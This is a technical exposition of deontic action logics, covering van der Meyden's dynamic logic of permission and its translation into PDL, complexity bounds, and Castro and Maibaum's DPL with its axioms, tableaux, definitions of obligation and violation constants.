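The translation preserves satisfiability. Given a DLP model, we sort the steps of each primitive action by colour, and every formula then has the same truth value as its translation in every world. In the other direction, a PDL model may have an a⁺ step and a b⁻ step between the same two worlds, x and y, but no policy set can both contain and omit the pair (x, y). We therefore replace each world y with two copies, y⁺ and y⁻, that agree on all propositions and have the same outgoing steps. For every primitive action a, each a⁺ step ends in a plus copy and each a⁻ step in a minus copy. The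 policy set consists of all pairs whose second world is a plus copy. The truth values of PDL formulae don't change, because each copy differs from its original only in its incoming steps.

Whether the translation is also truth-preserving depends on the vocabulary. If PDL has only the original action names, no truth-preserving translation exists. For example, if a model has a single a-step from one world to another, Perm(a)true is true at the first world when the policy set contains that step and false when the policy set is empty, but every PDL formula has the same value in both cases. If the vocabulary includes a⁺ and a⁻, the translation is true at the same worlds of the same model as the original formula, so a program that evaluates PDL formulas in a given system can also evaluate permission formulas there. Someone still has to supply the policy set, now by sorting the steps into a⁺ and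 a⁻.

Grant and Revoke change this sorting. To translate Grant(ρ₁, ρ₂)φ, one translates φ with new programs for every primitive action. PDL's tests, written ρ?, pick out the steps that change colour:

- The new green(a) is green(a) ⊔ (ρ₁?;red(a);ρ₂?), so that red steps from a ρ₁-world to a ρ₂-world become green.
- The new red(a) is (¬ρ₁?;red(a)) ⊔ (red(a);¬ρ₂?), which leaves the red steps that start outside ρ₁ or end outside ρ₂.

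Revoke is the same with green and red exchanged. In these clauses, ρ₁ and ρ₂ may contain deontic operators, provided that one translates them with the programs that were in force before the update. Demri's extension of DLP allows this, so a change of policy can depend on the current policies. For instance, an update can permit copying a file from the disk wherever downloading it from the network is already permitted, which Pucella and Weissman mention as something their logic cannot easily express. In *A reduction from DLP to PDL*, Demri compares such updates to van Benthem's sabotage modal logic, in which formulas can delete transitions from the model.

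### How hard the reasoning is

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given formula is true in some world of some model. For PDL it is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that an algorithm can solve it in time exponential in the length of the formula and that it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. DLP and its extensions contain PDL, so their satisfiability problems are at least as hard.

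Pucella and Weissman found the first upper bound on the complexity of satisfiability. They proved that every satisfiable formula with n symbols is true in a model with at most 2^(n²) worlds, and that checking a formula in a given finite model takes time polynomial in the size of the model, the policy set and the formula. An algorithm can therefore guess a model of this size and check it, so satisfiability is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions can be verified in exponential time. The bound also applies to van der Meyden's DLP, which had no known upper bound. Pucella and Weissman conjectured that the true complexity was the same as that of PDL.

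The translation of DLP into PDL replaces each primitive action with at most two, and each clause in the definition of red(α) adds at most two copies of parts of α, in the simple form all(…). The translated formula is therefore at most about quadratically longer than the original, and PDL's algorithm decides it in exponential time. Demri concluded that DLP is EXPTIME-complete.

Updates can make the translation exponentially longer. The new red(a) after a grant contains the old one twice, so a formula with n nested grants can lead to a program with 2ⁿ copies of a⁻. Running an exponential-time algorithm on the translated formula can therefore take doubly exponential time, the same 2EXPTIME bound as Demri's procedure for the extended logic. In 2007 Göller removed the extra exponential by translating into a version of PDL with compressed programs, which avoids writing out repeated parts, and showing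 that satisfiability for this version is still in EXPTIME.

| Logic | Upper bound before 2007 | Complexity since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| DLP | EXPTIME (Demri) | EXPTIME-complete |
| DLP with Grant and Revoke | NEXPTIME (Pucella and Weissman) | EXPTIME-complete |
| Demri's extension | 2EXPTIME (Demri) | EXPTIME-complete |

Pucella and Weissman's conjecture was therefore also right for their own logic. Adding permission, free choice and changes of policy to PDL does not raise its complexity class.

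### Free choice and standard modal logic

Van der Meyden claims in the abstract that free-choice permission "cannot be adequately represented in standard modal logics". This seems to conflict with the translation, which represents FreePerm in PDL, a standard modal logic.

They are compatible if the claim concerns logics whose operators range over what is possible and what is permitted, but not over what is unpermitted. Consider a world x with a single a-step, which is green and leads to y. Now add a red a-step from x to a new world z that agrees with y on every proposition, and let no steps leave y or z. This changes FreePerm(a)true from true to false in x. But no formula that uses only boxes and diamonds for "a-step" and "green a-step" changes its value in x, because the green steps are unchanged and the new a-step leads to a world where these formulas have the same values as in y. Perm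 and the operators of PDL therefore cannot define FreePerm, even together.

Standard deontic logic has the same limitation. Its operator O ranges only over acceptable worlds, but "every way for p to be true is acceptable" is false if p is true in some unacceptable world. Adding such a world can make the statement false without changing the value of any formula about the acceptable worlds.

The translation works because PDL can refer directly to the red steps through a⁻. FreePerm(a)true becomes ¬⟨a⁻⟩true, which means that there is no red way to do a. Anderson's constant V does the same for propositions, since □(p → ¬V) means that p is never true together with a violation. In DLP, the colours of the steps determine what counts as a violation. The translation can always move these colours into the worlds where the steps end, but this changes the model.

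## Castro and Maibaum's permission relation, 2009 to 2014

In van der Meyden's logic, a transition is permitted or not according to the two worlds it connects, so sober and drunk driving from *start* to *home* have the same status unless the modeller splits *home*. The computer scientists Pablo Castro and Tom Maibaum avoid this by attaching permission to a world and an event. *Deontic action logic, atomic boolean algebras and fault-tolerance* (Castro and Maibaum 2009) presents the resulting logic, DPL, which Castro developed further in a doctoral thesis the same year. Castro and Maibaum wanted to specify fault-tolerant systems, which keep working, perhaps less well, after something has gone wrong.

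### Language and models

A DPL vocabulary consists of propositional letters and a finite list of primitive actions. Action terms are built from the primitive actions and the constants 0 and 1 using choice, joint action and complement. As in Segerberg's logic, 0 stands for the impossible action and 1 for the universal action, though Castro and Maibaum write them as ∅ and U. Formulae are built with "not" and "if" from propositional letters, equations α = β, [α]φ, P(α) and Pw(α). F(α) abbreviates ¬Pw(α). DPL has no terms for sequences or repetition, but boxes can be nested, so [α][β]φ means that φ is true after α and then β.

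A model has five parts:

- a set of worlds
- a set of events
- transitions between worlds, each labelled with an event, such that an event leads from a given world to at most one other
- an interpretation, which assigns to each propositional letter the worlds where it is true, and to each primitive action the events in which it occurs
- a permission relation, which is a set of pairs (w, e), each meaning that event e is permitted in world w.

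The interpretation extends to compound action terms as before. Since an event has at most one result in each world, an action's result can be uncertain only because of what else happens in the same step. If driving sometimes ends in a ditch, the modeller has to add a primitive action such as "skid", even though nobody performs it on purpose.

In the drive-and-drink example, the permission relation for *start* contains the pairs (*start*, drive only) and (*start*, drink only), but not (*start*, both). The events "drive only" and "both" still lead to the same world, *home*. Leaving out the pairs (*bar*, drive only) and (*bar*, both) adds a norm against driving home from the bar. F(drive) is then true in *bar* and false in *start*, which Segerberg's logic could not express.

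### One event for each atom

The interpretation has to meet three conditions:

1. At least one primitive action occurs in every event.
2. For each primitive action, there is at most one event in which it occurs alone.
3. If several primitive actions occur in an event, no other event contains all of them.

Together, the three conditions ensure that an atom never denotes more than one event, so two events can differ only in which primitive actions occur in them. The first condition rules out the atom in which no primitive action occurs, the second covers atoms in which exactly one occurs, and the third covers the rest.

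The third condition is too strong for three or more primitive actions. If one can do a and b without c, and can also do all three, then two events contain both a and b, which the condition forbids. The axioms of DPL do not rule out this case, so they would be incomplete under the third condition. Castro and Kulicki state the condition that the proofs actually use, which is that every atom denotes at most one event. The results that follow are for DPL with Castro and Kulicki's condition.

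### Truth conditions

- [α]φ is true in w if φ is true in every world to which a transition from w leads, provided that the transition's label is an event of α.
- P(α) is true in w if the permission relation contains (w, e) for every event e of α.
- Pw(α) is true in w if the permission relation contains (w, e) for some event e of α.

The clauses for P and Pw do not refer to transitions. Castro and Maibaum wrote in 2014 that "the interpretation of deontic predicates is independent of the modal operators". By contrast, −α inside a box covers only transitions out of the present world, so the complement is relative to that world.

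Castro defines obligation by O(α) = P(α) ∧ F(−α), which means that every way of doing α is permitted and every alternative is forbidden. In *start*, the eight types of action then have the following status.

| Action | Its events | P | Pw | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | true | false | false |
| drive ⊓ −drink | drive only | true | true | false |
| drink ⊓ −drive | drink only | true | true | false |
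| drive ⊓ drink | both | false | false | false |
| drive | drive only, both | false | true | false |
| drink | drink only, both | false | true | false |
| −(drive ⊓ drink) | drive only, drink only | true | true | true |
| 1 | all three | false | true | false |

The only obligation is not to both drive and drink.

Like van der Meyden's logic, DPL avoids the two main objections to Meyer's reduction, because one step's status does not depend on another's.

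Permission is also independent of ability. In Castro's example, a cash machine is obliged to print a receipt after a withdrawal but has run out of paper. Printing is obligatory because the permission relation contains all the events in which the machine prints and no others. Yet [print]φ is true for every φ, because no transition from this world is labelled with a printing event. So none of O(α), P(α) and Pw(α) implies that α is possible. In Meyer's logic, Pw(α) implies this because it means that some execution of α ends without a violation. Castro's choice suits a specification that has to state what a system should do even when a fault prevents the system from doing it.

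### The axioms and the role of atoms

The axioms for boxes are those of a basic modal logic plus three laws: [0]φ is always true, [α ⊔ β]φ is equivalent to [α]φ ∧ [β]φ, and [α]φ implies [α ⊓ β]φ. The main deontic axioms come in pairs.

| Strong permission | Weak permission |
|---|---|
| P(0) | ¬Pw(0) |
| P(α ⊔ β) ↔ P(α) ∧ P(β) | Pw(α ⊔ β) ↔ Pw(α) ∨ Pw(β) |
| P(α) ∨ P(β) → P(α ⊓ β) | Pw(α ⊓ β) → Pw(α) ∧ Pw(β) |

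Two further axioms connect the operators. If α is possible (α ≠ 0), then P(α) implies Pw(α), because α has at least one event and all its events are permitted. The converse, Pw(γ) → P(γ), is guaranteed only when γ is an atom. An atom has at most one event, so if some event of γ is permitted, all of them are. Strong and weak permission therefore coincide for any atom that is not 0.

This makes it possible to derive strong permission from weak permission. Suppose that every atom in α is either weakly permitted or impossible.

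1. Each weakly permitted atom is strongly permitted, by the axiom for atoms.
2. Each impossible atom is strongly permitted, by P(0).
3. α is the choice between its atoms, so by the law for choice, P(α).

Conversely, a list of the permitted atoms determines the truth of every P(α) and Pw(α) in a world, as it did for von Wright in 1951. But DPL has such a list for each world, and its boxes describe how to get from one list to the next.

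The remaining axioms state that the choice between all the primitive actions is the universal action, that the same equations between actions are true in every world, that terms for the same action can replace each other, and that ⟨γ⟩φ → [γ]φ for every atom γ. The last axiom means that an event has at most one result.

### Completeness and compactness

Castro proves that DPL is strongly complete, meaning that φ is provable from a set of formulae Γ whenever φ is true in every world where all of Γ is true, even if Γ is infinite. To prove this, Castro shows that every consistent set of formulae is true in some world of a model built from the formulae themselves.

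1. Extend the set to a maximal consistent one. The worlds of the model are all the maximal consistent sets that contain the same equations between actions.
2. The events are the atoms that these equations do not make equal to 0.
3. An event γ leads from w to w′ if w′ contains every φ for which w contains [γ]φ. If γ led from w to two different worlds, one of them would contain some φ and the other ¬φ. Then w would contain ⟨γ⟩φ, and by the axiom for atoms [γ]φ, so both would contain φ.
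4. An event γ is permitted in w if w contains P(γ).

The last step is to show that a formula is true in exactly the worlds that contain it. If every event of α is permitted in w, then w contains P(γ) for each atom γ in α. There are finitely many such atoms, so the law for choice gives P(α). Segerberg needed Stone's theorem here, because an action in Segerberg's logic need not be a choice between finitely many atoms. If w contains Pw(α), the law for choice gives Pw(γ) for some atom γ in α. The axiom for atoms then gives P(γ), so the event γ is permitted.

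Compactness follows, meaning that a whole set of formulae can be true together if every finite part of it can, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many premises. Castro and Maibaum had already proved completeness and compactness for an earlier version of the logic in *A Complete and Compact Propositional Deontic Logic*. Compactness requires the list of primitive actions to be finite. Suppose there were infinitely many, a₁, a₂ and so on, and every event included at least one of them. Consider the formulae ⟨1⟩p, [a₁]¬p, [a₂]¬p and so on. Any finite number of them can be true together, since p can result from an action they do not mention. But they cannot all be true, because the event that leads to p has to include one of the actions.

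### A proof method and its complexity

*A Tableaux System for Deontic Action Logic* (Castro and Maibaum, 2008) gives a method that either proves a formula or produces a counterexample. The method assumes that the formula is false and works out what the world would have to be like, starting a new branch for each alternative. A branch closes when it contains a contradiction. If all branches close, the formula is a theorem. Each formula on a branch carries a label, the sequence of atoms that leads to the world where the formula is supposed to be true.

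Consider Pw(drive) → P(drive), with drive and drink as the only primitive actions.

1. Assume that Pw(drive) is true and P(drive) is false.
2. By the first assumption, at least one of the atoms drive ⊓ drink and drive ⊓ −drink is permitted. This gives two branches.
3. By the second, at least one of the same two atoms is not permitted. Each branch divides again, which makes four.
4. The two branches where the same atom is both permitted and not permitted close. The other two stay open, and each describes a counterexample. In one of them, driving sober is permitted and driving drunk is not, as in *start*.

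A formula ⟨α⟩φ also starts a branch for each atom in α, but places φ at a new label, since φ must be true after the transition. Deontic formulae never create new labels.

In the 2008 version, a formula such as P(α) added a formula for every atom in α, and the number of atoms can be exponential in the number of primitive actions. In 2014 Castro and Maibaum changed the rule so that P(α) adds formulae only for atoms that another formula on the branch has already introduced. An algorithm can then examine one branch at a time using memory polynomial in the length of the input, so the satisfiability problem for DPL is in PSPACE.

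DPL's PSPACE upper bound is better than the EXPTIME of van der Meyden's logic, but DPL lacks the repetition operator that causes much of the difficulty in PDL. Boolean modal logic is a closer comparison because it has the same operations on actions as DPL, except that its complement is absolute. Its satisfiability problem is NEXPTIME-complete, and EXPTIME-complete if the number of primitive actions is fixed. Castro and Maibaum prove only the upper bound for DPL, but expect it to be exact because the basic modal logic K is already PSPACE-complete.

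Castro had earlier proved decidability more simply in the thesis. Whether a formula is true in a world w depends only on worlds within m steps of w, where m is the nesting depth of its boxes. With n primitive actions, at most 2ⁿ − 1 transitions leave each world. Castro concludes that m(2ⁿ − 1) worlds are enough, but this bound is too low because the number of worlds can grow by a factor of 2ⁿ − 1 at every step. For two actions and two steps, a formula can require 13 worlds, while Castro's bound gives 6. The number is still finite, so the problem is decidable.

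### How many actions a proof must consider

A formula's validity can depend on the vocabulary. If drive is the only primitive action, Pw(drive) → P(drive) is valid, because drive is then an atom. Adding drink makes it invalid. Likewise, [a ⊔ b]φ ↔ [1]φ is valid if a and b are the only primitive actions, but not if there is a third. Castro and Maibaum call a formula locally valid if it is true in all models for a given vocabulary, and globally valid if this holds for every vocabulary. Global validity matters if the system may later become part of a larger one, in which other things can happen at the same time.

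It is enough to check one vocabulary of limited size instead of infinitely many. The existential formulae, whose truth requires some event to exist, are ⟨α⟩φ, Pw(α) and ¬P(α). Let k be the largest number of existential subformulae at any one level of nesting in a formula. Castro and Maibaum prove that if the formula is satisfiable in some larger vocabulary, it is satisfiable in one that contains its own primitive actions and at most k new ones.

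The proof starts with a model of the formula and keeps, for each existential subformula in each world, one event that makes it true. At most k events matter in any world. Some of these may involve the same actions from the formula and differ only in actions it does not mention. To distinguish these events, the proof adds new actions b₁ to bₖ, with a different one occurring in each event. To test whether a formula is globally valid, one applies the tableau method to its negation, with the new actions included. In the example, the negation contains two existential formulae, Pw(drive) and ¬P(drive), so two new actions are enough, though one also suffices.

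The new actions do not raise the complexity, although each can double the number of atoms. The algorithm can write an atom as a string with one bit per primitive action, and it needs only one atom per existential subformula. Testing for global validity is therefore in PSPACE too.

### The cost of a finite vocabulary

The theorems of DPL depend on its list of primitive actions. In most logics, replacing a letter in a theorem with a more complex expression gives another theorem. This fails in DPL because the axiom for atoms applies only to some terms. If a is the only primitive action, it satisfies Pw(a) → P(a), but an action term that covers several events does not.

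The modeller also has to list everything that can happen, including what the environment does. In the variant of the example that forbids driving home from the bar, the only permitted event in *bar* is one where the person drinks and does nothing else. By Castro's definition, the person is then obliged to drink. Adding a primitive action such as "walk" removes the obligation, but nothing in the logic shows that an action is missing from the list. Castro later relaxed the condition that every event must include a listed action, so that a component's model can include events that other components produce.

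### Four definitions of obligation

The relation between obligation and permission is more controversial than either notion of permission. Castro and Kulicki compare four definitions. The table's second column lists the actions that are obligatory in *start*, where only drunk driving is forbidden. The last row is for the case where driving sober is the one required event.

| α is obligatory if | Obligatory in *start* |
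|---|---|
| −α is forbidden: F(−α) | −(drive ⊓ drink) and 1 |
| −α is not strongly permitted: ¬P(−α) | −(drive ⊓ drink), drive ⊓ −drink, drink ⊓ −drive and 0 |
| α is permitted and −α forbidden: P(α) ∧ F(−α) | −(drive ⊓ drink) |
| every event of α is required | drive ⊓ −drink (and 0) |

Segerberg considered the first two. The first, which Meyer also uses, leads to Ross's paradox and makes the universal action obligatory in every world. In *Two faces of obligation*, Kulicki and Trypuz (2013) object that an obligation needs a positive justification, and that the lack of an alternative does not provide one. An obligatory action may also have forbidden instances. In *start*, for example, the universal action is obligatory, even though drunk driving is one way of performing it.

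The second definition has a worse consequence. It makes an action obligatory whenever some alternative to it is not permitted. If killing is forbidden and killing gently is one of several ways of killing, then killing gently is both forbidden and obligatory, because the other ways of killing are forbidden alternatives to it. In *start*, driving sober and drinking without driving are both obligatory for the same reason, though no one can do both in one step.

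The third definition, Castro's, has neither problem. It avoids Ross's paradox because O(post) forbids burning the letter without posting it, while O(post ⊔ burn) would require that to be permitted. Castro also considered a more lenient version, Pw(α) ∧ F(−α), which requires only some way of doing α to be permitted. If someone may press a red button only without pressing a blue one at the same time, and may do nothing else, the lenient version makes "press red" obligatory, although pressing both buttons is forbidden. Castro wants an obligation to include every detail, so the norm has to be O(red ⊓ −blue).

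The price is that at most one action can be obligatory in each world.

1. Suppose O(α) and O(β). Then P(α) and F(−β).
2. The action α ⊓ −β is permitted as a way of doing α and forbidden as a way of doing −β, so it is impossible. Every way of doing α is therefore a way of doing β.
3. By the same argument with α and β exchanged, every way of doing β is a way of doing α. So α = β.

Under Castro's definition, the obligatory action is the choice between all the permitted events. If everything is permitted, it is the universal action, and if nothing is permitted, it is the impossible action. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary duties. Kulicki and Trypuz describe someone who witnesses an accident in an office and ought to call the emergency services and to give first aid. Castro's definition cannot make both obligatory, because they are different actions.

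The fourth definition adds a set of required events to the model and makes α obligatory if all its events belong to that set. This allows several obligations, but an action can be obligatory while its alternatives remain permitted. If driving sober is obligatory in *start*, the person can still drink without driving and break no rule. Castro and Kulicki list two laws for this operator: the impossible action is not obligatory, and two obligatory actions are jointly obligatory. The definition satisfies the second law but not the first, because the impossible action 0 has no events and the empty set is a subset of every set, so 0 is obligatory. Both laws hold if α is instead obligatory when it includes all the required events and there is at least one such event. But then an obligatory action can have forbidden instances, and Ross's paradox returns.

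### Duties before and after weighing them up

Kulicki and Trypuz at first thought the third definition was useless because it allows only one obligation. In 2013 they concluded that it describes a different notion. Someone who looks at a situation from outside finds several "abstract" obligations in force, from laws, orders and promises. An agent who has to act combines these into a single "processed" obligation, which settles what to do, much as a judge works out from many legal rules what the defendant ought to have done. Castro's operator expresses the processed obligation, since it picks out the most general action that is strongly permitted.

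For abstract obligation, they introduce a separate operator, written Oₐ here, with five axioms:

- No action is both obligatory and forbidden.
- The impossible action is not obligatory.
- Oₐ(α) ∧ Oₐ(β) → Oₐ(α ⊓ β)
- Oₐ(α) ∧ F(β) → Oₐ(α ⊓ −β)
- Oₐ(α) → F(−α)

At the accident, Oₐ(call) and Oₐ(aid) give Oₐ(call ⊓ aid). Since smoking is forbidden in the office, the witness ought to call and give aid without smoking. If calling the victim's family is the only other primitive action, two events satisfy this duty, one with the call to the family and one without it. If both are permitted, the choice between them is also the processed obligation.

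The two notions agree in this way whenever there is at least one abstract obligation. Suppose α is the processed obligation and β is any abstract one. By the last axiom, −β is forbidden. Since α is permitted, every way of doing α must be a way of doing β. The alternatives to α are forbidden, so the fourth axiom gives Oₐ(β ⊓ α), which is Oₐ(α). The processed obligation is therefore the most specific abstract obligation. The permission relation determines the processed obligation but not the other abstract obligations, so two worlds with the same permitted events may differ in the duties that led to those permissions.

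### Adding time

O(α) concerns only the next step, so an obligation that the agent ignores disappears unless the specification renews it, a choice Castro leaves to the modeller. The formula O(α) → [−α]O(α) keeps a duty in force until the agent fulfils it. The contrary-to-duty norm O(α) → [−α]O(β) replaces an ignored duty with another.

To describe longer periods, the thesis adds the operators of branching-time logic, which cover all the ways a system may develop. ANφ means that φ is true at the next moment whatever happens, AGφ that φ is always true from now on whatever happens, and A(φ U ψ) that φ stays true until ψ is, whatever happens. So A(O(α) U ψ) expresses a duty that lasts until ψ is true. If no transition leaves a world, the system stays there, so ANφ is equivalent to φ at that world.

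Another new operator, Done(α), is true if the last event was an event of α, so [α]Done(α) and [−α]¬Done(α) are axioms. Its truth depends on the path that led to the present world as well as on the world itself. In the example, Done(drive ⊓ drink) is true at *home* after the drunk journey and false after the sober one, though *home* is the same world in both cases. The cash machine's norm is Done(withdraw) → O(print). Castro uses a tableau method to prove the extended axiom system complete.

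### Several permissions and the gentle killer

Contrary-to-duty norms are central to fault tolerance, because a recovery procedure states what a system should do after it has broken a rule. Castro and Maibaum use them to describe and reason about fault-tolerance mechanisms. If the second norm applies one step after the first, boxes are enough to separate them. But in Forrester's gentle murderer puzzle, both norms apply in the same step. With a single permission relation, DPL would require O(refrain) and O(refrain ⊔ gentle), where "refrain" means not killing and "gentle" means killing gently. Since only one action can be obligatory, refrain would be the same action as refrain ⊔ gentle, so killing gently would be a way of not killing. Since killing gently is also a way of killing, it would be impossible.

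The thesis therefore allows several permission relations in one model, one for each level of norms, with operators P₁, Pw₁, O₁, P₂ and so on. Each level has its own copy of the deontic axioms, and the completeness proof works for each of them separately. The puzzle then has five formulae:

- O₁(refrain): one ought not to kill.
- gentle ⊓ kill = gentle: killing gently is a way of killing.
- refrain ⊓ kill = 0: one cannot both refrain and kill.
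- O₂(refrain ⊔ gentle): one ought to refrain or to kill gently.
- AN Done(kill): the next action will be a killing.

Castro's model has a starting world with three events and two transitions.

| Event | Leads to | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| killing gently | a second world | forbidden | permitted |
| killing in another way | a third world | forbidden | forbidden |
| refraining | nowhere | permitted | permitted |

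O₁(refrain) is true because refraining is the only event permitted at level 1. O₂(refrain ⊔ gentle) is true because the two events it covers are exactly those permitted at level 2. Both transitions are killings, so AN Done(kill) is true. The five formulae are therefore consistent.

In this model the killer cannot refrain, since no transition represents refraining. The formula AN Done(kill) requires every possible next step to be a killing, so it turns the fact that someone kills into the claim that they have no alternative. O₁(refrain) remains true only because DPL allows obligations the agent cannot fulfil. If the last formula required only that a killing be possible, one could add a transition for refraining without changing any norm.

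P₂(gentle) means only that the norms of level 2 do not forbid killing gently. An event complies with all norms only if it is permitted at every level, and in the example refraining is the only such event.

Levels also help with the accident example. With one level for each source of duty, the norms become O₁(call), O₂(aid) and F₃(smoke), and both duties are in force together. If every event without smoking is permitted at level 3, the events permitted at all three levels are the ways of calling and giving aid without smoking. These events again make up the processed obligation. However, the modeller has to decide in advance which norms belong to the same level, and each level still allows only one obligation.

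### Recording violations

The permission relation determines whether the next event is permitted, and Done describes the last one, but neither records that a rule was broken several steps ago. A system that has to recover from a fault needs this information. The thesis therefore adds violation constants v₁, v₂ and so on, which are ordinary propositions reserved for this purpose. Unlike Meyer's V, they do not define any deontic operator, and the specification has to state which actions make them true or false. In the example, the formula [drive ⊓ drink]v₁ ∧ [drive ⊓ −drink]¬v₁ requires v₁ to be true at *home* after drunk driving and false after sober driving, so *home* has to be split after all. The permission relation avoids the split only if nothing later depends on how the person got there.

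Castro also offers an optional axiom that connects the constants to permission. Let V be true when at least one of the constants is:

¬V ∧ Pᵢ(α) → [α]¬V, for every level i.

An action permitted at some level does not create a violation if none exists. Under a stronger version, a permitted action never makes a false violation constant true, even if others are already true. A permitted action may leave existing violations in place, which is why Castro distinguishes permitted actions from recovery actions.

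The axiom does not fit well with several levels. In the gentle killer's starting world, killing gently is permitted at level 2. If no violation exists beforehand, the axiom therefore implies that none exists afterwards, although the killer has broken the level 1 norm. A modeller can avoid this by giving each level its own violation constant vᵢ and requiring only ¬vᵢ ∧ Pᵢ(α) → [α]¬vᵢ. Killing gently can then make v₁ true and leave v₂ false, as in Meyer's treatment of the same puzzle.

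## Can a violation constant replace the permission relation?

Meyer defines every deontic operator with a violation constant V, whereas DPL uses its violation constants only to record broken norms. If V could also define DPL's deontic operators, DPL would not need its permission relation. There seems to be no published translation of DPL into a logic with V, but DPL's definitions settle the question. The answer depends on whether a reduction may add symbols, whether it must work in the same model, and whether it only has to preserve satisfiability.

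### Why a reduction needs a new symbol

If we remove every pair from the permission relation of the drive-and-drink model and change nothing else, P(drive ⊓ −drink) goes from true to false in *start*. Every formula without P or Pw keeps its value, because that value depends only on the propositions, the events and the transitions. Therefore, as in the argument about van der Meyden's logic and PDL, no such formula is equivalent to P(drive ⊓ −drink). Castro and Maibaum remark that DPL interprets permission independently of the modal operators, and this result follows from that independence.

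*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* uses a different method to prove that none of its four modalities is definable from the others. It shows that, in a single model, the set of worlds where some formula with the modality is true differs from the set for every formula without it. The method also works for DPL. A model can contain two worlds that differ only in their norms. Both have the same propositions and no outgoing transitions, but every event is permitted in one and none in the other. Any formula without P and Pw is true in both worlds or in neither, while P(1) is true in only one, so no such formula is equivalent to P(1).

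The permitted atoms determine every P(α) and Pw(α), so a reduction only has to specify which single events are permitted in each world.

### One constant for many events

As in Meyer's logic, V cannot distinguish sober from drunk driving when both lead to *home*. Replacing V with another formula φ does not help, because [drive ⊓ −drink]φ and [drive ⊓ drink]φ always have the same value in *start*. Ju and van Eijck describe a related loss in Meyer's semantics. The sets of traces distinguish an action from its complement, but converting each set to a relation between worlds loses this distinction.

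A less direct use of V could represent which events are permitted in *start*, but it would leave no values to represent which are permitted in *home* and *bar*. V has three values, one for each world in the model, and three events need a status in *start*. By convention, V at *start* could represent the status of "drive only", V at *home* that of "drink only", and V at *bar* that of "both". A formula evaluated in *start* can refer to all three values.

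No such code works in general, because there can be more permission relations than ways to assign V to the worlds. Three primitive actions give seven events, so a model with 10 worlds has 70 permission facts, one for each event in each world. V has only 10 values, one for each world. There are therefore 2⁷⁰ possible permission relations, more than 10²¹, but only 1,024 possible assignments of V. Any rule that determines V from the permission relation must give two different relations the same V. These relations disagree about some event in some world, but every formula with V and without P and Pw has the same value in both models. So no translation that uses a single V preserves truth in the same model.

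The same count shows that at least seven constants are needed, since k constants have only 2¹⁰ᵏ distributions. Seven are enough if each stands for one event and is true in exactly the worlds where that event is permitted. P(α) then becomes the statement that, for every atom in α, the atom is impossible or its constant is true. With n primitive actions, this takes 2ⁿ − 1 constants. The translation preserves truth in the same model, but only by copying the whole permission relation into the list of propositions.

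Prisacariu and Schneider's logic of contracts, which Castro and Kulicki describe, falls between using one constant and using seven. For each primitive action, the world where a step ends can be marked "obligatory", "forbidden", or neither. Three primitive actions give 27 possible markings of a world, but seven events can be permitted or not in 128 ways, so these marks cannot represent every permission relation either. In the example, prohibiting "both" marks *home* with forbidden driving and forbidden drinking. Sober driving also leads there, so driving as such becomes forbidden.

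### Copies and dummy worlds

V can represent permission if every world records whether the last step was permitted. Castro and Maibaum point out that every satisfiable formula of DPL is true in a model shaped like a tree. In a tree, only one transition leads to each world, so V can mark the world without confusing two events. A tree may need many more worlds than the original model, and may even be infinite. Two copies of each world are enough, together with dummy worlds for events that cannot occur:

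1. Replace every world w with two copies, w⁺ and w⁻, in which the same propositions are true as in w. V is false in w⁺ and true in w⁻.
2. Add two dummy worlds, d⁺ and d⁻, with no outgoing transitions. V is false in d⁺ and true in d⁻. A new proposition D is true in these two worlds only.
3. If an event leads from w to v, let it lead from both copies of w to v⁺ if it is permitted in w, and to v⁻ if it is not.
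4. If an event leads nowhere from w, let it lead from both copies of w to d⁺ if it is permitted in w, and to d⁻ if it is not.

The translation makes three changes to a formula, where φ′ is the translation of φ:

- [α]φ becomes [α](¬D → φ′).
- P(α) becomes [α]¬V.
- Pw(α) becomes ⟨α⟩¬V.

In the example, "drive only" now leads from *start* to *home*⁺ and "both" leads to *home*⁻. The formula [drive ⊓ −drink]¬V is therefore true in both copies of *start*, and [drive ⊓ drink]¬V is false. The person is at home in both copies of *home*, so statements about where driving leads keep their truth values.

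To see that the translation preserves satisfiability, suppose first that a formula is true in a world w of a DPL model. Its translation is then true in both copies of w, by induction on the formula:

- From either copy of w, each event has exactly one transition, and it ends in a world without V exactly when the event is permitted in w. So all events of α end without V if P(α) is true in w, and only then. At least one does if Pw(α) is true, and only then.
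- The non-dummy worlds that α leads to from a copy of w are copies of the worlds that α leads to from w. If φ′ agrees with φ in those worlds, then [α](¬D → φ′) agrees with [α]φ in w.

For the converse, we start with a model of the translated formula, which need not come from this construction, so we add two conditions to the translation. D must be false in the starting world, and every event must lead somewhere from each non-dummy world within m steps of the starting world, where m is the nesting depth of the formula's boxes. The language can express the second condition as γ ≠ 0 → ⟨γ⟩true for each atom γ. To recover a DPL model, we delete the dummy worlds and count an event as permitted in w if it leads from w to a world where V is false. Since every event leads somewhere, [α]¬V is true in w exactly when every event of α is permitted there, and ⟨α⟩¬V is true exactly when some event of α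 is. Deleting the dummy worlds has the same effect on boxes as the clause ¬D, so the original formula is true in the starting world.

So a DPL formula is satisfiable if and only if its translation, with these conditions, is satisfiable in the language without P and Pw. In the models the construction produces, P(α) and [α]¬V are even equivalent in every non-dummy world. *Importing soundness and completeness in modal logics* (2026) notes that two modal languages can be equally expressive over a smaller class of structures even if they are not over a larger one. V and the permission relation are an example. One can also check permissions in a particular system by evaluating [α]¬V in its split model, but building that model requires the permission relation.

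### Permission without ability

The dummy worlds are necessary because a DPL model can permit or forbid an event that cannot occur. The cash machine without paper satisfies Pw(print) ∧ [print]false, so printing is permitted but impossible. Without dummies, this would translate to ⟨print⟩¬V ∧ [print]false, which is a contradiction because no printing event leads anywhere. A machine with an empty cassette may be forbidden to pay out more than the customer's balance. Without dummies, [overpay]¬V would be vacuously true because the machine cannot pay out anything, and overpaying would be strongly permitted. With dummies, overpaying leads to d⁻, so [overpay]¬V is false.

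One could instead add the laws P(α) ↔ [α]¬V and Pw(α) ↔ ⟨α⟩¬V to DPL directly, with no dummies. It would then be a theorem that every action except 0 is possible in every world:

1. Suppose that α ≠ 0 and that α is impossible in some world. Then [α]¬V is true there, so P(α).
2. By DPL's axiom connecting the two permissions, Pw(α).
3. Then ⟨α⟩¬V, so some event of α leads somewhere, which contradicts the assumption.

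These laws therefore suit only systems in which every event can always occur. Meyer's logic avoids the contradiction because it has no axiom that strong permission implies weak permission, so an impossible action is both strongly permitted and forbidden in it.

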